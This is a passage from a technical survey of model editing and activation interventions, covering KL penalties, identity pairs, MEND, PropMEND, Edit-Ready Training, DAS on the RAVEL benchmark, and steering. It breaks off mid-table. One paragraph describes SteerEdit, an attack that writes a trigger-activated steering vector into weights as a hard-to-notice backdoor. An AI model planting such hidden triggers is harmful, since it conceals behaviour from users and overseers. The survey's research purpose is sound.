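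De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) argue in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* that an edit should preserve the model's scores as well as its top answers, because some applications use the probabilities and would otherwise need recalibrating after each edit.

A compromise is to draw each label at random from p₀. The derivative for the "Paris" logit is then −0.1 for the nine labels in ten that are "Paris" and +0.9 for the one in ten that is something else, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Any one sampled label still moves the model, but the effects cancel over many samples, as they would with the soft target. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses this to retain a model's initial behaviour. It trains on the initial model's own answers to general prompts, which gives the gradient of the KL divergence without storing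 whole distributions. The answers have to be sampled at random, because always saving the most likely one would be the same as using hard labels.

### Why a single step ignores the penalty

Suppose an edit consists of one gradient step of size α. The new weights are

θ₁ = θ₀ − α × (gradient of L_edit at θ₀)

The weight λ has no effect on the first step, however large it is, because it multiplies a gradient of zero. From the next step on, the penalty contributes a gradient of roughly λFΔ, which grows with Δ, the change already made.

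In the two-number example from the previous section, the edit should shift the value for the target key (1, 0) by 1 and leave the bystander (0.8, 0.6) alone. The loss is half the squared error on the target, plus half the squared shift on the bystander when the penalty is on, with α = 0.5.

| Steps | Target shift, no penalty | Bystander shift, no penalty | Target shift, with penalty | Bystander shift, with penalty |
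|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The runs with and without the penalty are identical after one step. After ten, the edit trained with the penalty is a sixth weaker because the penalty slows it down. By thirty steps, it is almost as strong as the edit trained without the penalty, and nearly all the leakage is gone. Stopping at ten steps would therefore overstate how much protecting the bystander weakens the edit.

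One solution is to take more steps, as ROME does when it searches for a new value vector. Its default settings for GPT-J use 20 steps with a KL weight of 0.0625, according to Meng and colleagues. That is enough for the penalty to have an effect.

The other solution is to train an editor in advance. During training, a program makes a trial edit and measures the KL divergence at the edited weights, where its gradient is no longer zero. The program then uses the chain rule to trace that gradient back through the edit to the parameters that shaped it, and adjusts them. After many trial edits, even a one-step edit can be specific. The editor no longer needs identity pairs when someone uses it, because its training already included them.

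### Editors that learn from trial edits

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, applied this idea to the model itself. Their editor is plain gradient descent, which stops as soon as the model gives the desired answer or after a fixed number of steps. They train the model's starting weights, θ₀, to be easy to edit by differentiating through all the steps of a trial edit. The training loss sums the model's ordinary task loss, a penalty if the trial edit fails, and the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit.

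Editable training was tested on a small image classifier with 1,000 separate edits, each assigning a random label to one test image. An edit to the ordinary network changed its test error by 1.77 percentage points on average. Editable training reduced the average change to 0.86 points without making the unedited network less accurate. Raising the weight on the KL term tenfold reduced the change further, to 0.65 points, but increased the network's error before any edit from 6.3% to 7.2%.

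The quadratic approximation also helped in this experiment. Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method for preventing forgetting, penalises the squared change in each weight according to its importance, which amounts to using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Adding this penalty to the edits of the ordinary network lowered the damage from 1.77 to 1.24 points, but 1.9% of edits then failed.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Sinitsin and colleagues added a layer to a pretrained network and, as a control, fine-tuned it only to match the original network's predictions, with no trial edits. For the larger of their two networks, this cut the damage per edit from 9.05 points to 1.67, and adding trial edits cut it to 0.96. Much of the improvement therefore didn't come from practising edits. The control also lowered the network's error by about one point, probably because the new layer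 started from random values. The network was then not an exact copy of the original, so matching predictions gave a gradient.

Editable training requires retraining the model before anyone can edit it, which is a practical drawback. De Cao and colleagues avoided this by training a separate network, KnowledgeEditor, to produce the weight change. It takes as input the question, the old answer, the new answer and the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, and outputs a single update.

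They also replaced the fixed penalty with a requirement that the KL divergence on other inputs stay below a margin m. Starting with a tight margin could make the problem unsolvable, so they began with a loose one and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever the editor was changing more than 90% of the answers it was meant to change. Question answering has too many possible answers to sum over, so they approximated the divergence using a short list of likely ones.

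De Cao and colleagues compared this limit with a limit on the size of the weight change. Their comparison is some of the clearest early evidence for measuring preservation by the model's outputs rather than its weights.

| Task and limit | Edits that succeeded | Other predictions unchanged | Paraphrases changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, KL divergence | 98.8% | 98.1% | 82.7% |
| Fact-checking, size of weight change | 99.1% | 45.1% | 99.0% |
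| Question answering, KL divergence | 94.7% | 98.7% | 86.5% |
| Question answering, size of weight change | 99.1% | 46.7% | 97.2% |

Edits trained with the size limit overturn more than half of all predictions, so they naturally change more of the paraphrases too, which accounts for their better paraphrase figures. Training KnowledgeEditor on paraphrases as well raised its paraphrase figure on fact-checking from 82.7% to 95.3% without disturbing more of the other predictions. The missing generalisation therefore came from a lack of in-scope training examples, not from the KL limit.

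KnowledgeEditor worked on models with around a hundred million parameters but not on larger ones. Mitchell and colleagues designed MEND to scale further. For one example and one weight matrix, the fine-tuning gradient is a column times a row, so a small network can transform the two vectors separately instead of handling millions of entries. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Compute the fine-tuning gradient for an edit pair, such as the question about the British prime minister with the answer "Boris Johnson".
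2. Pass its two vectors through the editor networks and multiply the results to get the weight change.
3. Apply the change once.
4. Measure −ln of the probability of the new answer to a rephrased question, and the KL divergence on an unrelated question drawn at random.
5. Add the two, with a weight of 0.1 on the edit term, and adjust the editor networks to reduce the total.

The editor networks initially return the gradient unchanged, so training starts from ordinary fine-tuning and improves on it. Without that initialisation, edit success on a small GPT-2 model fell from 86% to 27%.

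Mitchell and colleagues also tested fine-tuning with the same KL term for up to 100 steps. They call this baseline an "oracle" because it needs the identity inputs at the time of the edit. The table shows results for editing text continuations in two models. Success is measured on both the edited prompts and variants of them. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss on held-out text, so a rise means the model has become worse at predicting that text.

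| Editor | GPT-Neo (2.7B): success | GPT-Neo: rise in perplexity | GPT-J (6B): success | GPT-J: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55% | 0.195 | 80% | 0.125 |
| Fine-tuning with KL | 40% | 0.026 | 36% | 0.109 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0% | 0.137 | 1% | 0.068 |
| MEND | 81% | 0.057 | 88% | 0.031 |

On GPT-J, adding the KL term cut fine-tuning's success rate by more than half and barely reduced the damage. The limit of 100 steps may partly explain this, since a penalty slows an edit down. MEND succeeded more often and did less damage, in a single step. On the small GPT-2 model, however, editable training did better than MEND, with 93% success and a perplexity rise of 0.094, compared with MEND's 86% and 0.225.

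MEND's edits could still affect questions they shouldn't. After an edit to a question about Mexico's president, the model gave the same name, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, for the vice president. The KL term had little chance to train the editor to avoid such errors, because a question drawn at random is hardly ever so closely related to the edit.

### Changing what the edit must carry over to

The edit term has a similar gap. MEND rewards the right answer to a rephrased question, and its edits reliably achieve only that. A model can learn that Keir Starmer is prime minister and still fail to say which year the prime minister was born. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) keeps MEND's KL term but replaces the paraphrases with questions whose answers depend on the new fact. It also computes the initial gradient from the whole text of the fact and edits more layers, including lower ones.

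RippleEdit, a benchmark of an edit's knock-on effects, includes questions whose answers don't appear in the text of the new fact. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 9.2% of these correctly before editing, 8.2% after a MEND edit and 22.4% after a PropMEND edit. MEMIT, the next-best weight editor, reached 12.7%.

PropMEND also raised accuracy on comparable questions that the edit should not affect, from 27.7% to 35.4%. The benchmark counts this as good specificity, but it is leakage by the definition of an identity pair, which requires those answers to stay the same even where they were wrong. The editor had trained on many questions in this style and may have made the model better at answering them.

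A synthetic dataset showed how far the training generalized. Each new fact linked an invented person or company to real entities, such as the countries where the person had lived, and the questions asked about those entities indirectly.

| What the editor had seen in training | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after a PropMEND edit |
|---|---|---|
| Both the entities and the relations | 8.0% | 64.0% |
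| The relations only | 6.8% | 34.7% |
| The entities only | 10.5% | 33.3% |
| Neither | 9.1% | 17.7% |

When Liu and colleagues put the paraphrases back into a version that edited fewer layers, accuracy on the familiar kind of question fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, while accuracy on unaffected questions barely changed. Both versions used the same KL term, so that term cannot be what trained the editor to propagate facts. With more than seven times the training data and a far larger editor, the first row of the table rose to 98.5%, but the last row stayed at 17.8%. Editors of this kind learn how far an edit should reach from the cases they are trained on, and this generalizes only partly to new cases.

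Current learned editors still use the same two terms. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains an editor to make long sequences of edits and choose which layers to change. Its KL term compares the model after each edit with the model just before it, not with the original, so the penalty restarts from zero at every edit and does not correct drift from earlier ones. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* instead keeps the initial model as its reference through every round of training. This prevents slow drift, but in an editing sequence it would also penalize earlier edits wherever they change the model's outputs on the identity inputs.

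### Edit-Ready Training

In all these methods, an algorithm computes the edit. By late 2026, general-purpose language models could also edit networks without such an algorithm, by reading activations and weights and choosing which numbers to change. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) asked whether training could make image classifiers easier to edit this way. Their method, Edit-Ready Training, follows the approach of *Editable Neural Networks*, but the edits it uses during training are of the kind that language models make.

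In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 5.5 edited ordinary classifiers. Over 90% of the time it changed the head, the final matrix that turns an image's features into a score for each class. It mostly raised the target class's weights and lowered the old class's weights on the few features that best distinguished the images in question.

Edit-Ready Training simulates such an edit several times in every training step:

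1. It picks a concept, such as a bird species, and a new class for it. Four "support" images of the concept define the edit, and images of other concepts serve as the reference set.
2. It averages the features of each group and subtracts one average from the other to find what sets the concept apart.
3. It writes a temporary edit into the head, using either the eight features with the largest difference or the whole difference vector. The edit is just large enough for the support images to favour the new class, on average, by a margin of 1 in the logits.
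4. It tests the edited head on four new images of the concept, which should now get the new class, and on the reference images, where the loss is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit.
5. It adds both losses to the ordinary training loss, updates all the network's weights and discards the temporary edit.

The program treats the pre-edit predictions as constants, so training can't reduce the KL term by moving them towards the post-edit predictions. The simulated edit takes only one step, but the reference loss still works because the program measures it after the edit and backpropagates it to the features.

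#### The test

Five language models then edited the finished networks: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and three with open weights (GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemma-4-26B). They never saw the images, had no access to gradients and could make at most eight edit calls. Each request included five or eight images whose predictions were to be changed, and 64 reference images labelled with the network's current predictions. These reference images and their labels are identity pairs with hard labels.

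There were nine settings, each combining a dataset, a type of network and one of three tasks. The tasks were to move a concept to another class (relabelling), to stop the network confusing one class with another, and to correct its frequent errors on a particular group, such as sketches of one class.

Ropinski and Kranz scored the edits on new images. For relabelling, success is the share of the concept's images that get the new class, and the side effect is the share of all other images whose predicted class changes. For the two repair tasks, success is the share of targeted errors that the edit corrects, and the side effect is the share of previously correct images outside the target group that become wrong. The net score is success minus side effect. It doesn't count changes in confidence that leave the top class the same or, in the repair tasks, changes from one wrong answer to another.

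The table gives net scores for the two strongest editors. "Standard" is ordinary training, ENN is a version of *Editable Neural Networks* whose training includes practice gradient steps on the head, and ERT is Edit-Ready Training. ResNets and ViTs are families of image classifiers.

| Setting | Astra: standard | Astra: ENN | Astra: ERT | Opus: standard | Opus: ENN | Opus: ERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
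| Relabel, Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Relabel, Waterbirds, ViT | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Relabel, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Relabel, CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Fix confusion, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Fix confusion, CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
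| Fix confusion, Entity-30, ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Fix subgroup, PACS, ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fix subgroup, PACS, ViT | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Edit-Ready Training raised the mean by 0.12 for both editors. Most of the gain came from Waterbirds and Entity-30, where standard networks were hardest to edit. On CIFAR-100 relabelling and PACS, standard networks were already easy to edit, and the extra training added little or nothing. Its lead over ENN, 0.03 for Astra and 0.04 for Opus, was not statistically significant. Its average effects for the open-weight editors, which ranged from −0.01 to +0.06 over eight settings, were not significant either.

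The gains came from stronger edits. Averaged over the nine settings, Opus's success rose from 64% on standard networks to 78% on edit-ready ones, but its side effects also rose, from 4.3% to 5.7%. Because the edits differ in strength, these figures don't show which networks would have fewer side effects at the same success rate. Astra's and Opus's edits lowered overall test accuracy by three to four points with every training method.

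The clearest change was in the size of the edit. On Waterbirds with ResNet-18, Opus's typical change to the head was about five times larger on standard networks than on edit-ready ones. This fits the aim of giving each concept a few distinctive features that a small edit can use. It isn't clear how much the reference loss contributes, because none of the four main ablations removes it. They vary the simulated edit, its location, the training seed and the number of edit calls. On CIFAR-100 and PACS, the edit-ready networks also used label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards less extreme probabilities, so comparing them with standard networks doesn't isolate the effect of practising edits.

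## How do interpretability researchers use the same constraint on activations?

Interpretability researchers study how a network arrives at its answers. To find where a model stores a piece of information, such as the country a city belongs to, they overwrite part of an activation during a run and see whether the answer changes. The weights stay the same, so the overwrite affects only that run.

Leakage is still a problem because one activation holds many facts. By the middle layers, the vector at the end of "Paris" carries the city's country, language, continent and more. Replacing it with Tokyo's vector could change the model's answers about all of these, so the swap wouldn't show which part of the vector encodes the country. An intervention on the country alone has to change answers about the country and leave answers about the language as they were. Researchers therefore train and test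 it as model editors do, with some examples where the answer should change and others where it should stay the same.

### Moving Paris to Japan

The usual method is an interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from a run on one prompt (the source) into a run on another (the base). Suppose the base is "Paris is in the country of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". A researcher runs the model on the source and saves the activation h_s at the end of "Tokyo". In the run on the base, the activation at the end of "Paris" is h_b. The researcher replaces it with

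h_b + Rᵀ(Rh_s − Rh_b)

and lets the later layers run as usual. The rows of R are perpendicular directions of length one, and Rh gives an activation's coordinates along them. If R has a single row, along which Paris has coordinate 2 and Tokyo has 5, the intervention adds 3 times that direction to Paris's vector and changes nothing perpendicular to it. If the model then answers "Japan", the direction affects the country.

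The *RAVEL* benchmark scores interventions of this kind on five types of entity, including 3,552 cities. Each city has six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. For an intervention on one of them, the benchmark gives three scores:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the source's value, as when "France" becomes "Japan".
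- Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer keeps the base's value. "People in Paris speak" should still give "French".
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolation.

Isolation applies even when one attribute implies another, so a perfect intervention that changes Paris's country to Japan would still leave its continent as Europe.

An intervention that did nothing would have a Cause score near zero and perfect Isolation, so its Disentangle score would be about 50%, which is a useful baseline for the results below.

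### Training on questions that should keep their answers

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions in R by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. It minimizes the negative log probability that the model gives the source's value after the intervention. All of its training prompts are about the target attribute, so nothing in the training prevents R from including directions that also encode the language.

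Multi-task DAS adds prompts about the other attributes:

L = L_cause + average of L_isolation over the other attributes

L_isolation is −ln of the probability of the base's own value, such as "French" for "People in Paris speak". *RAVEL* mostly keeps prompts that the model already answers correctly, so this label is usually also the model's top answer, which makes these prompts identity pairs with hard labels.

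*RAVEL* compared several methods on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives Disentangle scores for entities and for prompt wordings that the methods hadn't trained on. A neuron mask copies selected entries of the activation, while DAS can copy the activation's components along any directions.

| Method | Trained on isolation prompts? | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | No | 40.5% | 39.5% |
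| Sparse autoencoder features | No | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Neuron mask | No | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task neuron mask | Yes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | No | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | Yes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The isolation prompts helped both methods but helped DAS more. They added 8.3 points for new wordings but 3.6 for new entities, so some of what multi-task DAS learned was specific to the cities and people in its training data.

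A larger subspace generally raised Cause and lowered Isolation, because copying more of the activation also copies more of the other attributes. Multi-task DAS did well with a subspace only 4% of the activation's size.

Sparse autoencoder features scored slightly below 50%, the score for leaving the activation unchanged. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection, in this case 16,384. It trains without information about attributes, and a classifier then picks the features that best predict the country. A feature can predict the country without being the one the model uses to answer. The autoencoder also reconstructs the activation imperfectly, which alters the model's computation before anyone changes a feature.

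### Some attributes don't come apart

With plain DAS, an intervention on a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS removed most of these side effects and could separate language from continent, but it couldn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from any one training objective.

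The obvious test case, changing Paris's country without changing its language, is therefore one of the hardest. If the model uses the same directions for both attributes, an identity pair can reveal the conflict but not resolve it. A weight edit has the same problem when two prompts share a key.

Isolation also depends on the layer. For the country feature, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. An intervention in an early layer can change other attributes just because the model hasn't yet separated them from the target.

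### HyperDAS and the temptation to do nothing

DAS needs a separate search for each attribute, layer and token position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this search with a second network, which takes a description such as "the country of a city" and has access to the model's activations on both prompts. The network matches tokens in the base with tokens in the source and builds a subspace to copy between them, using 128 of 4,096 dimensions. It can also match a base token with itself, which leaves that token unchanged.

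HyperDAS's training loss treats isolation as *RAVEL* does. The label is the source's value if the description matches the question in the base prompt, and the base's value otherwise. On Llama 3 8B, a single HyperDAS network achieved the best results on the *RAVEL* benchmark at the time. Training a separate network for each entity type improved the results further.

But a network given both the description and the question can easily pass the isolation test by intervening only when they match. It would then score well without finding a subspace that separates country from language. Sun and colleagues masked the base prompt to guard against this shortcut. A researcher trying to explain the model would consider the shortcut cheating, but it is useful to someone who only wants to control the model.

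### Taking the targets from the model

In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis tested their activation method, PSI, on a version of the same task. Their rule for the target is

target = γ × source's reading + (1 − γ) × base's reading

A reading is the model's probability distribution over a list of possible answers. γ is 1 if the prompt asks about the attribute being changed, and 0 otherwise. When γ is 0, the result is the no-op target described earlier, so these prompts are identity pairs with soft targets. PSI doesn't need correct answers as labels, although this experiment used them to select its training prompts.

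The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes at the best layer. Half of the test prompts ask about the attribute under intervention, and the answers to the other half should stay the same.

| Method | Gemma 2 (2B): continent | Gemma 2: country | Gemma 2: language | Llama 3.1 (8B): continent | Llama 3.1: country | Llama 3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
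| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neuron mask | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| PSI | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

The raw percentages mean little without comparison to the random subspace, which scores about 50% by passing most of the tests that require no change. DAS's 67% for country on Gemma is 16 points above that baseline. The random subspace scores higher on continents, probably because some pairs of cities are on the same continent, so the expected answer is the same either way.

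The mask over autoencoder features is trained on the results of interventions, unlike the classifier in the earlier experiment. Even so, it beats the random subspace by at most six points on country and language, so the lack of supervision wasn't the only problem with those features.

PSI did worse than DAS in every column and worse than the neuron mask in two. Muratore and Mathis attribute the gap with DAS to the quality of the model's own distribution, which was often spread thinly over the list of countries, continents and languages. For continent, the correct value ranked first on only 43.8% of prompts. A target taken from the model is useful only if the list covers the answers the model would give.

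When the list did fit, soft targets worked well. In another experiment, Muratore and Mathis copied Gemma's choice among four options from one science question to another, and compared different training targets. On the 111 test pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, the base run gave the model's answer to the source question 85.9% of the time after training on the model's full distribution (the soft target), 79.3% after training on its top choice and 72.1% after training on the correct answer. Training on correct answers had fitted the subspace to the questions rather than to the model's own behavior, which the experiment was meant to study.

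### Why constant steering touches every input

An interchange intervention needs a source prompt. Steering instead adds a fixed vector to the activations, for example to change a model's tone or make it refuse more requests. A common way to get the vector is to average the activations on examples with the desired property and subtract the average on examples without it. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes that such vectors take little compute and are reversible, but that they act all the time, not only in the relevant context.

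Adding a constant vector s to a layer's activations can't satisfy an identity pair and still have the intended effect. Leaving an ordinary activation h unchanged requires h + s = h, so s must be 0, which removes the intended effect too. In the two-number example from the earlier sections, a constant push that shifts the target by 1 also shifts the bystander by 1, while the smallest weight edit shifted the bystander by only 0.8.

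The added vector must therefore depend on the input. AlphaSteer (2025), which steers a model towards refusing harmful requests, computes it from the activation:

s(h) = ΔPh

P is a projection that removes the main directions found in activations on ordinary prompts, so Ph is close to zero for those prompts and AlphaSteer barely changes the model's activations. AlphaSteer then fits Δ by regression so that ΔPh is close to a refusal vector on harmful requests. This is AlphaEdit's null-space method, with activations on ordinary prompts in place of preserved keys. It has the same weakness, since AlphaSteer may still change the activations on an ordinary prompt unlike those in the sample.

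Another option is to steer only on relevant prompts. SAKE (2025), which edits facts by steering, uses a scope detector to classify whether a prompt concerns the edited fact. If it doesn't, the model runs without intervention and its output is exactly the original. This is a stronger guarantee than a penalty gives, but it depends entirely on the detector being right. The detector can miss a paraphrase, which then gets the old answer, or wrongly accept an unrelated prompt, which then gets the full edit.

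A gate can also be gradual. It might set a separate steering strength for each layer and input, using a high strength only where it detects unwanted behaviour. Researchers can add such a gate to an existing steering method and train the two together.

The controller that Muratore and Mathis built for PSI goes further, because its formula guarantees that the push is zero when the requested log-odds match the model's current log-odds. Otherwise, the size of the push depends on the difference between them. On a multiple-choice task, the controller produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time. The same kind of controller reached 81.7% in a subspace found by DAS and 34.2% in a random one.

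### A weight edit that was really steering

A weight edit can also produce steering whose strength depends on the input. Adding a rank-one matrix uvᵀ to an MLP's second matrix, W, changes its output for an input h by

uvᵀh = (v·h)u

As in a ROME update, every token moves along the same direction, here u, and only the amount v·h varies.

A well-known edit from late 2026 works this way. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, better at mathematics without using gradients. The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can read and write weights directly.

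Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, set out what the edit did:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair contained a piece of useful reasoning and a version that went round in circles.
2. It ran the texts through the model, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted to get a "loop direction" u.
3. It measured how far each column of W pointed along u, and subtracted a multiple α of that component from the column. With α = 1 the component disappears, and with α = 6 it becomes five times as large in the opposite direction.
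4. It applied α = 6 to the 64 columns that wrote most strongly along u on looping text, in each of two layers.

On training problems, removing the loop component from every column raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%. The final edit reached 55%, while the same kind of edit with a random direction reached 12.5%.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argued that the edit is activation steering with a strength that varies linearly with the current activations. In their view, Astra had acted like a clever researcher who combined a known technique with synthetic data. They improved the edit further by keeping its direction u and training v, which they call a sensing vector. The mathematics supports their description of the edit. The prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't say how to fix it, so Astra chose the method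 and direction itself.

#### Adding the identity pairs

Astra picked its columns for their effect on looping text. Barry added an explicit requirement to leave useful reasoning alone. Using the model's own answers, Barry marked some tokens as looping and others as productive, and had a solver find the v with the smallest total absolute size such that

v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens, and |v·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

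The productive tokens serve as identity pairs with a small tolerance, ε. No v met every condition, so the solver added a penalty for each violation. The table compares the results on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Edit | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | None |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | About 130,000 |
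| Barry's v with Astra's u | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | About 16,300 |
| Barry's v with u from the model's own answers | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | About 16,300 |

Barry's edit scored as well as Astra's while changing an eighth as many weights, so the extra constraint did little harm to performance. But the scores count correct answers and don't measure how much less the productive tokens moved.

These results also come from a model that almost always looped. Before the edit, 93% of its answers to MATH-500 hit the token limit, so the edit was meant to change its behavior on nearly every test question. Even a constant change to the activations would have had few other questions to harm, and Barry found that a steering vector had the same effect as the edit.

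*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a weight edit whose effect hardly varies with the input. Syed fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, and most of the change was in the weights for channels whose activation is nearly the same for every token. If such a channel always has a value near c, changing its column of weights by d adds about cd to the output at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as the fine-tuning.

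With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's about 46%, and a combination of Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's reached 62.2%. An edit written into the weights is therefore selective only if v·h is small on the inputs where the model's behavior should stay the same.

An edit that has no effect on ordinary inputs can also be hard to notice. *Scalpel and Brush* describes SteerEdit, an attack that writes a steering vector into an MLP matrix so that the vector activates only when the input contains a trigger. Such a backdoor has excellent specificity on every input without the trigger.

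### Does the model normally use that pathway?

An intervention that works as intended on both kinds of prompt still might not show how the model works. Makelov and colleagues (2024) pointed out that intervening on a subspace can change an answer through a normally dormant pathway. They called this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates, x and y. The value of x depends on the city's country, but later layers don't use x. Increasing y would push the answer towards "Japan", but y is zero in every ordinary run, and the model gets the country from somewhere else.

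| Activation | x | y | Push towards "Japan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (base) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo (source) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris with Tokyo's x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris with Tokyo's y | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris with Tokyo's coordinate along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Copying either coordinate alone has no effect. But Paris and Tokyo differ by √2 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, so intervening on that direction adds (1, 1) to Paris's activation. This switches on y and changes the answer. DAS searches for a direction that changes the answer, so it could well choose this one.

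Identity pairs don't rule this out, because the isolation test checks for side effects and a dormant pathway may have none. If y affects only answers about the country, the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French", and the subspace gets a perfect Isolation score.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *RAVEL*, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would include some intuitively good explanations. They also argued that the examples found in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their subspaces. The first objection is about what to call an illusion, and it doesn't make the diagonal in the table a correct account of how that network finds the country.

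A more flexible search can more easily add something new to the model instead of finding what is already there, so Sun and colleagues limited the information available to their network. Muratore and Mathis restricted themselves to linear subspaces for a similar reason. They also accept that passing an interchange test doesn't prove that a subspace is the right one, or the only one.

One of their experiments suggests a way to check. They found a subspace for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions labelled with capital letters, and then changed the labels without retraining. With lowercase labels in both prompts, the intervention always worked. When only the source used digits, it worked on 92% to 96% of pairs, but when only the base used digits, it worked on 45% to 49%. The unedited model answered 95% of the digit questions correctly, so it must have found the answers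 to those some other way.

Someone who only wants to control a model may accept an unusual pathway as long as other answers stay the same. Finding a variable and controlling it are partly different tasks. When Muratore and Mathis trained the subspace and its controller together, 97.5% of requests succeeded in one run, compared with about 90% when they added a controller to a finished subspace. But joint training also made the subspace 1.9 points less accurate in interchange tests, averaged over three runs.

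## Which inputs should be held fixed?

The methods described so far all need someone to supply the identity pairs. If there are too few pairs, or they are too unlike the edit, the edit also changes the model's outputs for inputs that nobody listed. If the pairs include inputs whose outputs ought to change, they train the model against changes that should follow from the edit. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change its country to Italy, but an identity pair that holds the country at France trains the model to keep the old answer.

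Identity pairs mostly come from four sources. The examples in the table are for the edit that moves the tower to Rome.

| Source | Example | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | A paragraph about beetles, or some code | General abilities |
| Same relation, other subjects | Which city is the Louvre in? | Similar facts about other things |
| Other facts, same subject | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | Whatever else the model knows about the tower |
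| Shared words, different meaning | Which state is the Las Vegas replica of the Eiffel Tower in? | Prompts that only look like the edited one |

A prompt can belong to more than one row. "The Louvre is in the city of" has the same relation as the edited prompt and nearly the same wording.

### Random text

Random text takes the least work to collect, because the same sample works for every edit. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all use it, as a covariance matrix usually computed from Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues argue that Wikipedia is too narrow. It contains little mathematics or code, so an edit can disrupt the directions a model uses for those with little effect on the preserved keys.

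Their alternative, Moir, computes the same matrix from 100,000 passages that the model itself generates, each up to 256 tokens long and continuing from a single random token. Without the random token, more than half of OLMo-2's passages began with the same chat-formatting marker, and many read like replies to a user. Generating the text takes about two hours per model, and every later edit can reuse the matrix.

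Kwon and colleagues tested this on three models. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for Wikipedia text and the second for Moir. "New answers" is the share of new-answer tokens that the edited model predicts correctly.

| Model, editor and edits | New answers | Neighbouring facts | GSM8K mathematics | GSM8K before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (7B), MEMIT, 2,000 at once | 82.9% / 76.7% | 48.1% / 42.9% | 35.1% / 48.3% | 77.3% |
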